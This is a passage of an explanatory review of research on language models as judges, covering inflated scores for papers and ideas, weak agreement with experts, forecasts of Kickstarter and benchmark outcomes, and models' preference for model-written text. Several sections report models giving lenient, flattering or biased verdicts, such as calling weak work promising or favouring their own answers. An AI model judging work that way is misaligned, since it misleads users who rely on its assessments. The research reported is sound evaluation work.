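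Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, because the study compared ChatGPT with the original human marks. A second lecturer would also tend to score the lowest-marked essays higher and the highest-marked ones lower. The article doesn't report how a second human marker compared, so it's unclear how much of the pattern is specific to ChatGPT.

When the evidence is too weak to tell two essays apart, a marker should give both a mark near the average, as with GPT-5-mini's estimates for the typists. This doesn't justify GPT-4o's peer-review scores, which clustered at 6 to 7 when the human average was about 5.

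Some of the models that Sunkavalli and Rao and Callison-Burch tested marked essays more harshly than people did. The criteria, the students and the human markers' standards affect the comparison.

Language models can score text higher than people do even when there is no author to encourage. Search engine developers measure search quality using human ratings of how well passages of text answer a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate passages on a scale from 0 ("non-relevant") to 3 ("perfectly relevant"). Depending on the model and the set of queries, the models rated 45–67% of passages higher than people had, and only 5–12% lower.

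Part of this imbalance comes from the scale, because any wrong score for a passage that deserves a 0 is too high. But the models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score. They more often rated it somewhat relevant, much as GPT-5-mini avoided the lowest ratings for chief executives.

Yu and colleagues also asked the models to choose the better of two passages, which avoids the problem with the scale. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a tie if the model changed its choice. Between 24% and 45% of comparisons ended in a tie, including nearly a third of those between one of the best passages and an irrelevant one. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right 85–93% of the time.

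When these models had a stable preference, it was usually for the better passage, but often they didn't have one. The probabilities the models assigned to their ratings and choices were almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones, which made them no help in telling the two apart. When the researchers shortened passages while keeping the meaning, the ratings tended to fall, so some of the score depended on presentation, as it did with the rewritten papers.

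This test had no user to flatter, so the generous ratings must have some other cause, such as a bias against the label "irrelevant" or a tendency to mistake matching words for a good answer. Preventing flattery might not make the ratings less generous.

### Differences between model families

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, whether a model scored papers higher or lower than people did depended on the model. They had 12 models review 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, with the same instructions apart from each conference's rating scale. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did.

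The models differ most clearly in how often they gave a score of 8 or more. For ICLR 2025, the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of rejected papers, posters and two grades of talk. Llama gave at least an 8 to 97% of these papers, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 87%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 20% of them that high, GPT-5.4 scored 4%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored none.

OpenAI's small models became much stricter over time, from 62% for GPT-4.1-mini to 9% for GPT-5-mini and then to zero. Google's hardly changed, at 86% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. So not every developer's models become stricter as they improve. Strictness also doesn't guarantee good judgement. If a model never gives an 8, its scores can't single out the best papers, just as Llama's can't single out the worst.

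The instructions also affect the scores. In Baumann and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. But the GPT-5 models in Li and colleagues' benchmark were fairly strict. The two studies used different papers and review forms, so they don't show whether the model or the instructions caused the difference.

Asking a model to be critical doesn't always stop it from overrating work. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5-mini to look hard for weaknesses. For each possible score, they also gave it an example paper that had received that score from all its human reviewers. The model still overrated weaker papers, though its scores for strong papers were closer to people's. Its scores also changed considerably when the researchers varied how critical they asked it to be.

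Most of the models in these tests used a narrower range of scores than people did, but whether they scored too high depended on the model and the instructions. In the ICLR 2026 comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not overrate rejected papers, an improvement on GPT-4o. A user can get some idea of what a model's high score means by asking it to score several pieces of work known to be poor. If it gives them all an 8, its 8 for a new paper is no evidence that the paper is good.

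## Whether a model's verdict on an idea matches experts and later results

Reviewers can't check a research idea or a business plan the way they can check a paper's experiments, because nobody has carried it out yet. Researchers can test a model's verdict on an idea by comparing it either with experts' judgements or with what happens when somebody tries the idea. The two tests can give different results, because experts are also guessing.

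### Hypotheses rated by scientists

Bao and colleagues ran the largest comparison with experts. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract the puzzle behind each paper, leaving out the authors' answer. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses. Authors received five of the hypotheses for their own paper and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they were to pursue it. The study received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

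Three models rated the hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering. All three date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality.

This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because they were predicting the judgements of individual scientists rather than the average of a panel. Some scientists are harsher than others, and a model can't predict how harsh an unknown one will be. Even two human reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2026 paper correlate at only 0.18.

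The judges' scores were lenient and narrowly spread. They clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists' average rating was near the middle, and differences in taste don't explain that gap. When the researchers prompted the judges to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of the judges' ratings rose by only 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 9.

The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so the survey doesn't show which were more novel.

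Models were rarely negative when proposing hypotheses, too. Human authors predicted that something would have no effect in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, no model did.

### Scoring ideas or comparing them

Bao and colleagues also tested whether judges could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist preferred. The same scientist rated both hypotheses, so differences between harsh and generous raters don't affect the comparison. The judges either scored each hypothesis separately or saw both and chose one. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the scientist.

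| Judge | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate scores | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct choice | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1, separate scores | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1, direct choice | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, separate scores | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct choice | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Reward model trained on biologists | 62% | 67% | 69% |
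| Reward model trained on social scientists | 62% | 67% | 64% |

Gemini's 30% on novelty is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it often gave both hypotheses the same score, which can't match the scientist's preference, rather than because it preferred the wrong one. When the researchers made the judges choose one hypothesis, all three scored above 50%. Even then, their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

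The last two rows show reward models that Bao and colleagues trained. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and taught it to give higher scores to the hypotheses that scientists had preferred. They report that these models did up to 27% better than leading judge models that scored each hypothesis separately, a relative improvement equal to about 14 percentage points on average. The lead was only 3 to 8 points over o4-mini when it chose directly between hypotheses, and o4-mini's results covered all fields, while each reward model was tested only on its own field. Much of the advantage therefore comes from avoiding ties and vague scores, which a user can also do by asking for a comparison.

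Bao and colleagues say that their reward models exceeded agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61%. They measured that figure on conference submissions, where different people were judging finished papers, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward models could predict a biologist's opinion of a hypothesis better than another biologist could.

The scientists weren't neutral either. They knew that models had written the hypotheses, and scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue them, even when the rated quality was the same. Scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true. A reward model trained on such ratings will partly learn the scientists' taste, or their dislike of AI.

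### Newer judges and longer proposals

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, tested more recent judges on full research proposals. They gave 14 models and several research agents (systems that put a model through a series of steps) the same background literature and asked each for a proposal. Then 105 computer scientists compared the proposals in pairs, without knowing which system wrote them, and cast more than 6,000 votes.

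Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the experts' overall preferences best, at 72.6%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came second with 68.8%, GPT-5.1 scored 64.3%, and the much older GPT-4o came last with 59.5%. These figures give half credit when the experts called a tie, and random guessing would score about 51%. All 14 judges did worse on feasibility, where the best scored 64.6% and only three scored above 60%.

These scores are higher than those in Bao and colleagues' study, but the task was probably easier. Some of the weaker systems wrote only a brief overview while others supplied equations and a plan for experiments, so a judge could often predict the experts' choice from how complete each proposal was. Length alone doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. When two systems were about equally good, experts chose the longer proposal 53–59% of the time, depending on the criterion, and the judges did so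 about as often.

Two experts who saw the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Gemini's higher score of 72.6% doesn't establish that it is better than the experts, because the 56.8% is probably a stricter measure than the one Chen and colleagues applied to the judges. The experts also scored 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An alpha that high is impossible with 56.8% agreement unless alpha gave partial credit for near misses, such as a tie against a win.

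The systems that wrote the best proposals weren't always the best at judging them. Experts ranked GPT-5.1's proposals first, but it came ninth as a judge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge but ranked tenth of the 24 systems as a writer.

### What happens when researchers try the ideas

A model's agreement with experts is useful only if the experts are right. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having researchers carry out ideas that expert reviewers had already scored. The ideas were for research on language models, and an earlier study had collected them from human experts and from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of them, 19 human and 24 from the model, to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details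 such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
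| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on every measure afterwards. The human ideas' scores barely changed except on overall quality, where both groups' scores fell.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the fall, because the researchers didn't select ideas for their high scores. Poor work on the model's ideas doesn't seem to explain it either. People spent somewhat less time on them (94 hours against 113), but reviewers thought both groups had followed the original idea equally closely and written equally good code.

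With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that human ideas were better in the end. It gives much stronger evidence that the model's ideas lost their lead, because each idea's later score can be compared with its own earlier one.

A model judge that reproduced the experts' first scores perfectly would have made the same mistake, putting the model's ideas 1.2 points ahead on effectiveness when they ended up 0.7 points behind. The early scores for individual ideas correlated only weakly with the later ones in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about the model's ideas.

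The ideas covered one field and came from a 2024 model, so newer models may well propose ideas that hold up better. But human reviewers can still make the same mistake with a better model's ideas, because an idea can sound effective when it is well described, and the problems appear only when someone tries to make it work.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

Paying researchers to try every idea is expensive. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, used a cheaper test: whether an idea resembled research that later succeeded. Jiang had Llama 3.3 70B generate 200 ideas in ten areas of AI. For half of them, it could look up papers published before June 2023. For the other half, it got only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea that resembled none of them scored 0. Otherwise, it received the score of its most successful match:

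paper's score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a leading conference accepted it

Ideas based on earlier papers scored 0.297 on average, compared with 0.119 for ideas written without any reading. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two groups almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. It rated the ideas written without reading as more novel and likely to have more impact. One proposal, for a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, was too broad to match any paper, but the judge gave it 8 out of 10.

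The judge may well have overrated vague, ambitious ideas, but the gap in scores between the two groups overstates how much better the literature-based ideas were. Of these ideas, 81% matched at least one later paper, against 42% of the others. Among ideas with a match, the average score was about 0.37 (0.297 / 0.81) for the literature-based ideas and 0.28 (0.119 / 0.42) for the others. Most of the gap therefore comes from whether an idea resembled any later paper. An idea that starts from existing papers is likely to resemble the next few papers on the subject, whether or not it is good.

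The test also penalises originality, because an unusual idea scores 0 if nobody else publishes anything like it within 30 months. Jiang found that, among the literature-based ideas, those the judge rated more novel scored lower (a correlation of −0.29), and concluded that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But the penalty for originality could also contribute to that correlation. Chen and colleagues found that experts' preferences had almost no relation to how closely a system's proposals resembled the paper that researchers actually wrote from the same literature.

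Another problem is that Llama's training data ran to December 2023, so it could have included papers from the first six months of the period treated as the future. This overlap matters less for the comparison between the two groups of ideas, because both came from the same model, but some ideas that seemed to anticipate later papers may have been recalled from the training data.

### Forecasting which idea will work

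In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used benchmark scores as a more direct outcome. They collected methods that researchers had already tested on the same benchmark, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked models which of two methods had scored higher. They kept 869 of the dataset's 11,488 pairs for testing.

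GPT-5 chose the right method in 61.1% of the test pairs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 20–25% before training on the other pairs and 77.1% afterwards. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose the right method whichever order the two were presented in, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

GPT-5 did no better when the difference in results was large. It got 62% of the closest pairs right and 56% of the most lopsided ones, although there were only 91 lopsided pairs in that group. The trained model's accuracy rose from 71% on the closest pairs to 85% on the most lopsided, as we would expect if it had learned something about what works. It may have learned partly that newer methods usually beat older ones, because it did noticeably better on the most lopsided pairs when the newer method had won.

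Its advantage nearly disappeared outside language processing. On pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, the top trained versions of Qwen scored 46–49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. These scores may be no better than guessing, since a judge that tossed a coin once for each pair and kept its answer in both orders would be right 50% of the time. A simple rule such as "choose the longer description" would also give the same answer in both orders.

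The result was more encouraging on a separate test set built by other researchers. One of the trained models scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for an earlier system that used GPT-4.1 and could look up papers. However, the trained model often gave superficial reasons for its forecasts, such as one idea being more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. A correct forecast can come with a worthless explanation, so a persuasive explanation is little reason to trust a forecast.

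These results show that a model can learn to predict some outcomes from a description if it is given thousands of past results. There are few comparable records for new businesses, whose success also depends much more on timing, money and the people involved than a benchmark result does.

### Do experts agree about business ideas?

The warning about early enthusiasm probably applies to business ideas too, since founders and investors also judge plans before anyone has carried them out. The exact figures from research don't apply to business, but several studies have tested models on business ideas directly.

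For *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that models had developed from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in the relevant field, but often agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. For products based on language technology, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 on market size and −0.23 on whether customers needed the product. A negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

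Four versions of the open model Qwen3, given only the scoring instructions, also had close to zero agreement with the experts on many qualities. They did better after seeing examples of the same expert's past scores, which helped more than examples from other experts. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the experts applied different but fairly consistent standards. If so, a model's prediction that "experts would like this idea" could be right for one expert and wrong for another.

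*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that model judges' rankings of marketing ideas typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less, and that switching to another judge often changed the order.

The result was better for complete business plans. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a business school's startup competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average of the three to five investors who had judged each plan. The correlation was highest for finances (0.57) and low for innovation (0.21).

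The investors' agreement with each other was only 0.25, but GPT-3.5 had the easier task of matching their average score. We would expect a fifth investor's scores to correlate with the average of four others at about 0.38. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, still did better than that. The comparison can't show whether GPT-3.5 was more lenient than the investors, because the researchers first adjusted both sets of scores to have the same average and spread.

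In a separate experiment, 250 people with investment experience rated business plans written by GPT-3.5 slightly higher than entrepreneurs' plans for the same problems. Nobody built the businesses, so this lead could disappear in practice, as it did for the model-generated research ideas.

### Pitches to investors

In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 31 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. They asked it to assess each pitch, advise the entrepreneur, and say "deal" or "no deal". GPT-4 was right 58.1% of the time and said "no deal" to only 39% of the pitches that the investors had turned down.

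The published rates imply that 18 of the 31 pitches got a deal and that GPT-4 recommended 21, including 13 of those 18. The share that got a deal was therefore 62% among the pitches GPT-4 recommended and 58% overall, so its approval was almost useless for predicting what investors would do.

The same model did much better when it had to grade eight factors, including market size, barriers to entry and financial expectations. This version recommended 13 pitches, and 12 of them got a deal. It also correctly identified 92% of the rejected pitches. The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, because a statistical model trained on the outcomes of other pitches seems to have made the final decision. The sample is also tiny, and GPT-4's training data may have included coverage of some of these televised deals.

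People who ask for a general opinion may not notice that it is uninformative. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted more than half of a model's incorrect solutions as correct.

### Predicting what a new product will raise

The strongest evidence in favour of models comes from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that don't exist yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models' forecasts for 30 American technology projects that were still raising money. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because all the projects had launched after the models' training data ended and the researchers published the forecasts before the results were known.

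The researchers gave 19 models summaries of 30 projects, each about 500 words long, without the product's name or the amount raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers also asked 346 managers to make three comparisons each, and three investors with business-school training to rank all 30 projects.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
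|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Picking the best of 19 models after seeing their scores overstates its ability, and the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). But most of the GPT-5 models also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result wasn't a lucky exception. The lead over the managers was clear, though their combined ranking was based on an average of only about 2.4 opinions per pair.

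General ability was a poor guide to forecasting skill. The two Claude models were among the best available at the time but ranked near the bottom of the models tested. The smallest of three Gemma models beat the largest. The test covered only 30 projects, so some of these differences may be noise.

The study is the strongest evidence against the claim that models can't predict which ideas will succeed, because several models ranked pitches well when they had to choose between them. It doesn't show that their praise is reliable, since the models never had to judge whether a project was good and none of the requests came from a founder. A model could order 79% of the pairs correctly and still call all 30 campaigns promising when their founders asked.

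Kickstarter pledges are also an early verdict, because backers responded to a description, as did the reviewers who first scored Si and colleagues' research ideas. The models predicted which descriptions would attract money, but a project that raises a lot can still deliver late, work badly or never ship.

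## Whether models favour text written by models

A language model can't try a kettle, so it can judge the kettle only by its description. If models prefer descriptions written by models, a seller can improve a kettle's chances of being recommended by having ChatGPT rewrite the listing, and an author can do the same with a paper's abstract. The model's praise would then partly reflect whether a model wrote the text.

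Researchers use the term "self-preference" both for a model favouring its own writing and for a model favouring text written by models in general. If each model favoured only its own writing, a listing written by ChatGPT would have an advantage with ChatGPT but not with Claude or Gemini. The same listing would have an advantage with all three if models also favoured each other's writing.

### Preferring their own answers

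Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better. If two models agreed about quality, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time. The total was above 100% for every pair of models.

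GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the versions that recognised them best also favoured them most. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition caused the preference, but said that the correlation didn't prove this.

One innocent reason for a model to choose its own answer is that the answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers, and looked at pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

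That 86% may overstate the bias, because a model that got a problem wrong may misjudge anybody's answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On general knowledge questions, for example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answer 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so only the difference of 23 points counts as self-preference.

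Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control, although about half of the individual tests still found a statistically significant effect. The effect reversed on the news summaries, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. Each of these results rests on between 59 and 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. Even so, they leave little of the original evidence that models favour work because they recognise it.

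### A taste for predictable text

Another explanation is that models favour text they find predictable. A model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, and the same probabilities show how much another writer's text would surprise it. After "the kettle comes to the", a model expects "boil" and would find "opera" very surprising. Perplexity averages this surprise over a text of *n* words:

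perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The perplexity is 2 if every probability is 0.5, and 10 if every probability is 0.1, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that gave higher scores to predictable text would seem to favour its own writing.

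Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models favour their own writing, using pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared. GPT-4 had the largest apparent bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Some of this gap could be sensible guessing, since the published counts show that people preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs, which gives an unsure judge good reason to choose it.

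Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity for six open models. Four of them favoured predictable replies more strongly than people did, and whether they had written a reply themselves made little difference. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested on the model with the largest bias.

Predictability also explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's perplexity and the judge's preference for it, which accounts for roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. The judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

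### One product, two descriptions

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether models generally favour text written by models. They collected human descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote a competing description of every item. For products, the model got a list of features taken from the human advert, and for papers it got the full text without the abstract. For films it got only the title and year, so it had to supply the plot from memory.

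The same five models then chose between the two descriptions, seeing each pair in both orders. They were asked which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy, not which text was better written. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

| | People, GPT-4's text | Models, GPT-4's text | People, GPT-3.5's text | Models, GPT-3.5's text |
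|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, so a judge that cared only about the item would be expected to choose each about 50% of the time. People leaned towards the human-written adverts for products, but this preference was much weaker than the models' preference for model-written text.

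The weak part of the study is its human group of 13 research assistants. Only six judged each type of item, and none of them was choosing something to buy. Six unusual people could explain the 12-point gap on films much more easily than the 53-point gap on products. Critics also suggested that the models might just be responding to good communication. In *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), the researchers answer that this is why they count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. They suggest a halo effect, in which a polished AI style makes the product itself seem better.

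The percentages may understate the models' preference. Some judges often chose the description that came first, and others the one that came second. Since every pair appeared in both orders, these choices split evenly and pull the result towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from the published counts and found that, where the records allow a check, order alone typically decided about 40% of the items.

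Żatuchin also used the data to separate the two habits. In the simplest terms:

share choosing the model's text = average + appeal of the writer + judge's liking for models' text + bonus for the judge's own text

On products, judges chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Over all three types of item, judges chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often. That difference could be due to chance, and the data make a difference much above 4 points unlikely. Each of the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the counts are public.

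These judges therefore all favoured text written by models, so a seller wouldn't need to know which model the buyer uses. Laurito and colleagues call the result a "gate tax", because people would have to pay for a good model just to get fair treatment from other people's models. If every seller paid, none would have an advantage, but a seller who stopped paying would fall behind. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

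### Research papers without research

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on whole papers, and its latest version uses reviewers from 2026. The researchers took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write a competing paper from each one's keywords. The models predicted their results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped any claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper.

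All three model reviewers gave the model-written papers higher scores on average:

| Reviewer | Human papers | Model-written papers | Human papers accepted | Model-written papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The differences are only 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10, but they had a large effect on decisions. The researchers accepted any paper that averaged at least 6, and many papers were presumably close to that score. With Gemini as the reviewer, an advantage of 0.14 points corresponded to an acceptance rate 24 percentage points higher. GPT-5.5 favoured papers by DeepSeek models about twice as much as DeepSeek's own reviewer did, so DeepSeek's reviewer showed no special bias towards them.

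General leniency doesn't explain GPT-5.5's preference, because it gave the human papers almost exactly the same average score as the real ICLR reviewers had, which was about 5.41.

To see whether the model-written papers deserved their scores, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the reviewers had most strongly favoured the model's paper. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who had written which. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model's in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

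This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With two judgements per pair, the count was 17 against 10, with 3 ties, which could easily be due to chance. The pairs were also chosen for having the widest gaps, where the model reviewers were most likely to be wrong, so people might have judged the other 85 pairs differently. Still, the human judges clearly didn't share the models' enthusiasm for these 15 papers.

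Changing only the wording gives a more direct test of style. When a model rewrote 40% of a human-written paper while keeping its results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The model reviewers also seemed biased against papers about models' failures and risks, scoring them 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even though human reviewers had given both groups the same scores.

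The advantage is harder to find at real conferences. Sharma, Joachims and Dean found that most of the apparent favouritism disappeared when they controlled for quality. Pangram found that papers with more AI-generated text received lower scores. Authors who rely heavily on AI may submit weaker work, which could hide any benefit from the style.

### When the judge knows who wrote it

In these tests, the judge was not told who the author was. Labelling a text as AI-written can have the opposite effect from AI style, making models favour the text less. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, in which Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models write statements on 24 controversial topics and then say how far they agreed with them. With no author named, the models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Most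 models agreed slightly less with a statement when the researchers attributed it to another AI than when they attributed it to a person.

The study measured agreement with opinions, so it doesn't show that a kettle listing marked "written by AI" would do worse. But it suggests that a model can favour AI style without favouring AI authors. Telling a model that it wrote a text itself may have a different effect. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two sets of news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own on one set, but the labels made no clear difference on the other.

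### When the preference appears

Style has the most influence when the judge must choose and the options are otherwise alike. The product test created these conditions. Its instructions told the judge to pick only one product even if the two were "more or less functionally identical" (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024, earlier version). Style might matter much less in a choice between a good kettle and one that leaks.

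However, judges don't always favour their own answers when quality is equal. Żatuchin cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. Judges may also somewhat favour related models. Żatuchin reports that in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from four families of open models, which never scored their own output, favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

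According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. The preference can also disappear when there is a definite right answer. In another study Żatuchin cites, a program checked whether each answer followed its instructions, and four models showed no detectable self-preference, though the test could have missed effects of up to 13 points.

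A model may also misjudge its own output because it doesn't know what good work looks like. Even leading models fall short of people on some open-ended tasks. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

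If the difficulty that Roytburg and colleagues identified extends to such tasks, a model that can't produce good work will also struggle to recognise it. Either this weakness or a preference for models' style could mislead someone who has a chatbot rewrite a business plan and then asks it which version is better. The chatbot might choose its own version even if the rewrite removed the plan's best idea.

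## How AI-generated reviews differ from human ones, and how common they are

Models can favour each other's writing only if it differs from people's in a way they can detect. The difference between AI-generated and human hotel reviews is obvious across thousands of reviews but hard to see in a single one.

In *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026) started with 56,593 TripAdvisor reviews from 2002 to 2012, before a chatbot could have written them. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produce two new versions of each. For the rewritten version, the model was given the guest's review and ratings and improved the text, as a customer might ask it to. For the ratings-only version, it wrote a full review using only the guest's scores for things like cleanliness and service, the dates of the stay and some basic facts about the hotel.

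| | Human | Rewritten | Ratings-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 188 | 265 | 201 |
| Different words across all reviews | 193,493 | 103,269 | 18,299 |
| Average similarity of two reviews | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Main emotions found, out of 28 | 22 | 14 | 9 |

The similarity figures measure how close pairs of reviews are in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For the last row, software picked the strongest emotion in each of 1,000 reviews. Admiration was the most common one in the AI-generated reviews.

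The share of distinct words within a single review was almost the same for human reviews (87%), rewritten ones (86%) and ratings-only ones (84%). So a shopper won't notice a poor vocabulary after reading one AI-generated review, but might after reading twenty. The total vocabulary of the human reviews must include many misspellings and place names, and a model given only ratings has no information about details such as a broken lift.

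The AI-generated versions were also slightly more positive and less negative than the originals. Each kept the original's rating, so the more positive tone came from the model. The AI-generated versions were 41% longer, and Ziv and colleagues didn't check whether the extra words included claims the guest had never made.

### What a recommender system learns from them

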